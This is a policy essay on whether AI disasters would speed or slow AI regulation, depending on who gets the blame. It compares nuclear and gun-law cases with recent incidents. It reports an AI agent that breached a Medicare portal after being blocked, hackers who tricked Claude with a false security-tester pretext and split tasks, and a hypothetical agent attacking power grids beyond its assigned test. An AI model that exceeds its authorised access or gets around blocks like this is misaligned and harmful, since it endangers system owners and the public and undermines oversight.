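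This is a sensible account of the politics, and several features of AI support it. People tend to be angrier about harm that someone caused than about natural disasters, which may partly explain why nuclear accidents led to stricter rules while COVID-19 led to little preparation for the next pandemic. One commenter on lc's post added that laws limiting an industry's growth are easier to pass than laws that spend public money, because voters do not notice the growth they lose. Another pointed out that regulation works much better if advanced AI needs expensive, specialised hardware than if anyone can build it on an old laptop. The most advanced systems still need a great deal of computing power, though smaller ones are widely available.

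The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks because the American industry was already in decline before the Three Mile Island accident. Opponents of nuclear technology also had much less success against weapons than against power stations. A commenter on lc's post suggested that an AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on ordinary people buying powerful chips while AI laboratories continued their work.

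Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to advanced AI development, thought lc's title was too confident. He found it entirely plausible that a warning shot would slow AI overall, or that it would speed AI up. He doubted that a warning shot would turn a badly failing response into a reasonable one unless the world was already close to that, and lc agreed.

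lc's scenario does not contradict the five-step argument, because the culprit is an American company. lc also assumed that rules in the United States and Britain could slow AI worldwide, partly because most of the important researchers lived there and companies that moved abroad would lose their funding. That was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now. By Abiri's account, the performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so strict American rules would leave a strong competitor untouched.

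Another reason to expect restraint is that AI might threaten everyone, which would make earlier disasters a poor guide. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a school shooting before acting because their own lives were not at stake. If they believed that AI might kill them too, they would presumably take it as seriously as a possible war. On this view, they might not need a disaster to persuade them, just as governments grasped the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had used one.

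This may be right about what politicians would do if they believed in the danger. But Trump said in September 2026 that robots taking over the world was "not going to happen", and a smaller disaster might not change his mind. Nuclear weapons are also a mixed precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union both said after the Second World War that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they failed to agree on how to achieve it and built tens of thousands of warheads.

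A rival's disaster could also be evidence against the technology everywhere. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its AI, American laboratories that use similar methods should worry about losing control of theirs. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power after Chernobyl, when Western governments could point to real differences in reactor design. Arbel and Tokson describe how Chinese and American companies copy each other's techniques, and how some Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones. A claim that only Chinese AI could fail this way would have little technical basis, but it might still work politically, as similar reassurances did in France and Britain in 1986.

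In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kreps told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because both value AI for global competition.

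### The same power failure with two culprits

Suppose an AI agent gets into the control systems of several American electricity companies during a heatwave and opens circuit breakers. Twenty million people lose power for three days, and 300 die.

Investigators first trace the agent to an American AI company. A customer had asked the agent to test one electricity company's security, and it went on to attack others. The blackout gets enormous attention because millions of voters lost power. Voters blame the AI company, its customer and the electricity companies with weak security, which all blame each other. Politicians in both parties can attack the AI company with little political risk.

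The company might say that a more capable agent would have known when to stop. But a simpler remedy is to keep agents away from the power grid until someone has tested them properly. A president who favours speed could call this one company's mistake, but the administration that banned two models in June 2026 because of what users might do with them would find it hard to ignore 300 deaths. The company would also face lawsuits, a risk that Sacks raised in his reply to Amodei. Opponents of new rules would still mention China, but they would be asking voters to accept more risk from an industry that had just killed people. The most likely result is tighter control of agents in essential services, perhaps with tests before release. A general limit on building more capable AI would be much harder to pass.

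Now suppose the breakers open in the same way and the same number of people die, but investigators conclude that Chinese military hackers sent the agent. The disaster gets at least as much attention. China denies responsibility, and American officials keep some of their evidence secret, so the public has to take their word for it. The new incident channel might help prevent a military clash but would do little to reduce the anger.

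After an attack blamed on a foreign rival, officials can use Bessent's argument that the best protection is a lead in AI. The government spends more on AI for cyber defence and retaliation, and companies ask for faster approval of data centres and fewer state rules. A senator who proposes slowing down American AI has to explain why the country that was attacked should be the one to stop. The technology is just as dangerous whether or not a rival is blamed, but it is easy to say so only when no rival is blamed.

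The second case would still produce some restrictions. Congress might require electricity companies to improve their security, and the government might further limit China's access to chips. It might also restrict the release of American models that could attack a power grid, especially if the hackers had used one.

The outcome would be harder to predict if a Chinese company's agent had caused the failure by accident. American officials could blame Chinese carelessness and carry on, as French officials did after Chernobyl, or both governments could treat it as a warning about agents in general. The first response seems more likely if relations were already bad. An agreement would be easier to reach if China admitted the accident quickly and shared what it knew.

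### Why "doubles" is not a forecast for AI

The estimate that mass shootings double the number of laws loosening gun restrictions in Republican-controlled states comes from comparing states, so it doesn't show that an AI disaster would double the number of laws that speed up AI. The United States has only one national government, and other countries would not be an unaffected comparison group, because they would hear about the same disaster and many would respond to it. The method also misses nationwide responses, which matter most after a national disaster.

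The doubling also applies only to legislatures under Republican control. Democratic and Republican voters have long disagreed about guns, but neither party has a settled position on AI. Both Cruz and Schumer talk about beating China, although Democrats more often argue that well-designed rules would help. Some people in each party want much stricter control of AI. Nobody can yet predict how Congress would respond just by knowing which party holds power.

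The study counted laws and left out executive orders. American AI policy has come largely from the president, through orders, plans and export controls. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so there is little federal regulation to loosen. The closest equivalent to a law loosening gun rules would be an act overriding state AI rules. But a government could also speed up AI by buying more of it, approving power stations or lending money for data centres, and a count of laws would miss most of these measures.

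Faster development and new rules can also happen together. In one week of November 2026, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips and agreed with China that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That same week, Bessent insisted that American companies must stay ahead. The gun estimates left out mixed laws, but mixed responses might be the most common kind after an AI disaster.

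The deadliest shootings provoked more restraint than ordinary mass shootings do, so an AI disaster that killed hundreds might too. But the September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people and led to two wars.

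## How governments have responded to AI incidents, by who was blamed

No government has yet had to respond to a large AI disaster that it blamed on a rival. The closest evidence comes from smaller incidents since January 2025, which were blamed on Chinese hackers, Chinese companies, American companies or nobody in particular. When American officials blamed Chinese hackers or companies, they mostly tried to keep American technology from reaching China. Australia responded to a breach by an American company's AI agent with plans for a regulator and heavy penalties. These responses roughly fit the argument about foreign blame, but the incidents also differed in the harm they did and in which government responded.

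### DeepSeek's release in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it for free. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, because investors doubted that AI would need as many of its chips as they had thought. Like Sputnik, R1 was a rival's success that hurt nobody. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

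Most of the American policies that favoured speed came before 27 January, when panic over DeepSeek sent Nvidia's share price down. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January, the day he took office. On 21 January he stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Two days later he signed an order on American leadership in AI. A timeline that began with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model would make these steps look like a response to it.

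The measures that clearly followed were restrictions on the Chinese product. Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state government devices on 31 January, and Australia barred it from federal government systems four days later. In April the US government began requiring licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. The government dropped that policy in July. Officials had discussed limiting the H20 since the Biden administration, so DeepSeek probably affected the timing of the licence requirement more than the idea for it.

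### Chinese hackers and an American model

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the closest real case to a foreign attack with AI. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and traced it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The hackers persuaded Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

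SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news report on the campaign, gives Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80–90% of the work. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but broke into only a few. Claude also made things up, such as login details that did not work.

Anthropic attributed the attack with "high confidence", but it had also made the tool the hackers used. Some security researchers complained that it had published none of the technical traces that would let others check its account. Policymakers could blame the Chinese hackers who ran the attack or the American company whose safeguards failed to stop it.

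After hackers used Anthropic's Claude in a cyberattack, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat who had represented Newtown in the House at the time of the Sandy Hook shooting, called for AI regulation to become an urgent national priority. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify about the attack. Anthropic, meanwhile, argued that the abilities the hackers had exploited also made Claude essential for cyber defence. It was already presenting more capable AI as protection without any government prompting it.

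No new federal law or spending seems to have resulted from the campaign. On 11 December, four weeks after the disclosure, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Later that month the governor of New York signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A researcher who counted policies after the event, as Luca and colleagues counted gun laws, would record one loosening measure and one tightening measure. But neither depended on the campaign, since the House had voted to block state AI rules in May and New York's legislature had passed its bill in June.

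### The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025.

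In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI said that the companies had taken billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used intermediaries to get round geographic limits, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies were firm about the companies but more careful about Beijing, which they thought was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a much weaker charge than directing them.

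The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a normal research technique, but they complain that the Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use and threatened American technological leadership. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended the practice in talks that July. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

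The agencies advised companies on how to detect and block distillation, but the advice is not legally binding. Two months later, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The policy of limiting access dates from 2022, and it is hard to tell how much the accusation contributed to the decision to tighten it.

The accusation gives political support to a race, because it presents China as a country that takes what it cannot build. It could also support caution about releases, since it fits Arbel and Tokson's point that speeding up can help a competitor. American officials responded by trying to protect the US lead and seem not to have considered slowing down.

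### The OpenAI agent that breached a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research team asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its requests, it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read program files and wrote a small test file to the server.

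OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of runs. It told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address the public uses to report security problems. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The cause was unusually clear because OpenAI reported its own agent. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said he had told Sam Altman that the delay and the email to a public mailbox were both unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Albanese set up a taskforce, referred the breach to a parliamentary committee on AI, and asked for advice on whether OpenAI had committed an offence.

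On 10 November the government announced its response, which Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes. It plans to do the following:

- create a regulator that can impose large penalties on AI companies that breach mandatory safety and security rules
- penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly
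- consider a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm

The third item comes from a review the government commissioned after the breach, and ministers said they had accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, explained the criminal law changes with a comparison to gun accidents, saying nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". He also wanted the government to use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do, so even a response built around rules included some faster adoption of AI.

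None of this is law yet. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Labor will need votes from other parties to get it through the Senate. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

#### What Australia had planned already

The breach strengthened a policy that Australia had already chosen. The government had created an Office of AI in July to oversee national standards (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). In a June poll by the Lowy Institute, 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. A few days before Albanese revealed the breach, Australia joined more than 20 countries, led by Finland and Norway, in calling for controls on the most advanced models.

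So the breach almost certainly did not create the planned AI standards. It probably had more influence on the parts that match its details, such as the duty to report incidents quickly. It may also have influenced the possible offence of failing to prevent harm, because that idea came out of the review.

#### A foreign company from an allied country

This was foreign blame only in the literal sense that OpenAI is not an Australian company. Albanese blamed the company, not the United States, which is Australia's main military ally. A journalist asked whether a state might be behind the breach, though Albanese had already traced it to OpenAI's own research.

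Australia also wanted to keep doing business with OpenAI. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman in California in early September to discuss working together on advanced models, before ministers knew about the breach. Albanese met technology leaders there later that month. Australia banned DeepSeek's app from government systems in 2025 because of the risk it might pose. It does not appear to have imposed a similar ban on OpenAI, even though an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system.

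Companies from allied countries are not necessarily easy to regulate, however. *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines* (Stan, 2026) describes American pressure that September over rules unrelated to AI agents. The White House grouped the proposed fines with digital services taxes, which Trump has threatened to punish with tariffs. The Lowy Institute commentary *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* is more optimistic, arguing that smaller democracies are gaining the leverage to set their own terms because they can attach conditions to a company's access to their markets.

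### American companies under investigation at home

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models.

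The investigation is the clearest sign that blaming American companies can lead to restraint under an administration that favours speed. But the commission is using its existing powers against unfair or deceptive conduct, and such investigations can end in a settlement, a fine or no action. The investigation also began before Australians learned of the Medicare breach, so it cannot have been a response to it.

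Trump and Albanese both knew, or could easily have known, that an American agent had broken into a government system, but neither changed his general position on AI. In the week that Albanese disclosed the breach, Trump used a speech at the United Nations to reject calls for countries to rein in AI together, according to AAP's *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*. Albanese said he would keep pressing for guardrails.

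Without a federal law on AI safety, states have written their own, and California's is much like New York's. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this patchwork to persist after the Democratic gains in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could bring tougher oversight, closer ties to Europe and a federal standard. A federal standard could tighten or loosen the rules, depending on whether it overrides stricter state laws.

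### Water systems and outages without a clear culprit

The incident that most disrupted people's daily lives may have had nothing to do with AI. On 28 July 2026 officials in Minnesota revealed that hackers had attacked more than 30 water systems (ABC News, *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say*, 2026). The officials did not ask anyone to stop drinking tap water. The attack extended beyond Minnesota, and three days later Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reported that some utilities had told customers to boil their water and had switched to running their equipment by hand. The FBI issued an alert (Shea, *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*, 2026).

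On 30 July, investigators were still looking for the source of cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems, according to the Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). The warnings about Iran gave the public a likely suspect before any official finding. No public evidence seems to connect the attacks with AI, so they are a poor test of AI policy, but they suggest how quickly people can come to suspect a foreign rival.

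The first response consisted of warnings and manual controls. Binding security rules for water companies are harder to adopt, even when officials name a foreign attacker. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three Republican-led states and two water industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October. A month later, hackers linked to Iran attacked a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but the agency did not reinstate the requirement.

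A run of outages in November 2026 attracted even more attention. Between 11 and 17 November, faults hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that officials and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

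AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations have been hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hasty repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence gave this explanation for the National Security Agency's outage. In October, Australia took down several government websites for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. Such events are disruptive but leave politicians with nobody obvious to punish, and no major AI rule or spending programme seems to have come from them so far.

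### How far the responses fit the blame

The table sets out the official responses. It leaves out company statements and proposals by individual legislators.

| Event | Who got the blame | Main official response | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Nobody (a Chinese company's success) | App bans on government devices, temporary chip limit | Chip limits and the push for speed |
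| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Chinese state hackers | Congressional questions, no known new law | Dispute over state AI laws |
| Distillation, 2026 | Six Chinese companies | Public accusation and security advice | Chip limits |
| Medicare breach, 2026 | OpenAI | Planned regulator, penalties and possible criminal offence | AI standards law |
| Safety incidents at US companies, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Subpoenas under existing law | Not clear |
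| Attack on water systems, 2026 | Unknown, with suspicion of Iran | FBI alert, manual operation | Not clear |
| Outages, 2026 | Nobody | No known AI rule | None |

Responses to China tended towards export limits and protecting the American lead. There is little sign that any of these events directly led to new defence spending, as Sputnik did. When companies were blamed, officials responded with rules or investigations. No government in the table responded to an incident by limiting how capable its own country's AI could become.

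The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the two groups of incidents differ in kind. DeepSeek's release and the distillation campaigns were about competition, so the competitive response to them is unsurprising and is a poor guide to how officials would respond to deaths. Only the espionage campaign was both blamed on a foreign country and involved harmful use of AI, and it led to very little policy in either direction.

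The responding governments differ too. The strictest response to a company came from Australia, which has no company racing to build the most advanced models and so gives up little by regulating them. The United States has most of the leading companies. Italy and France differed in a similar way after Chernobyl, and what each country would give up by regulating may explain the contrast between Australia and the United States better than blame does. It is fairer to compare responses within one country. The US administration investigated American companies and briefly banned two Anthropic models, but it also restricted China's access to chips, which is some evidence that blame affects the choice of policy.

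The harm was also very small. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and the government found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal records. A disaster that killed hundreds might persuade a government to abandon its plans, as the Parkland shooting did in Florida. These incidents are not evidence against that, because none put a government under comparable pressure.
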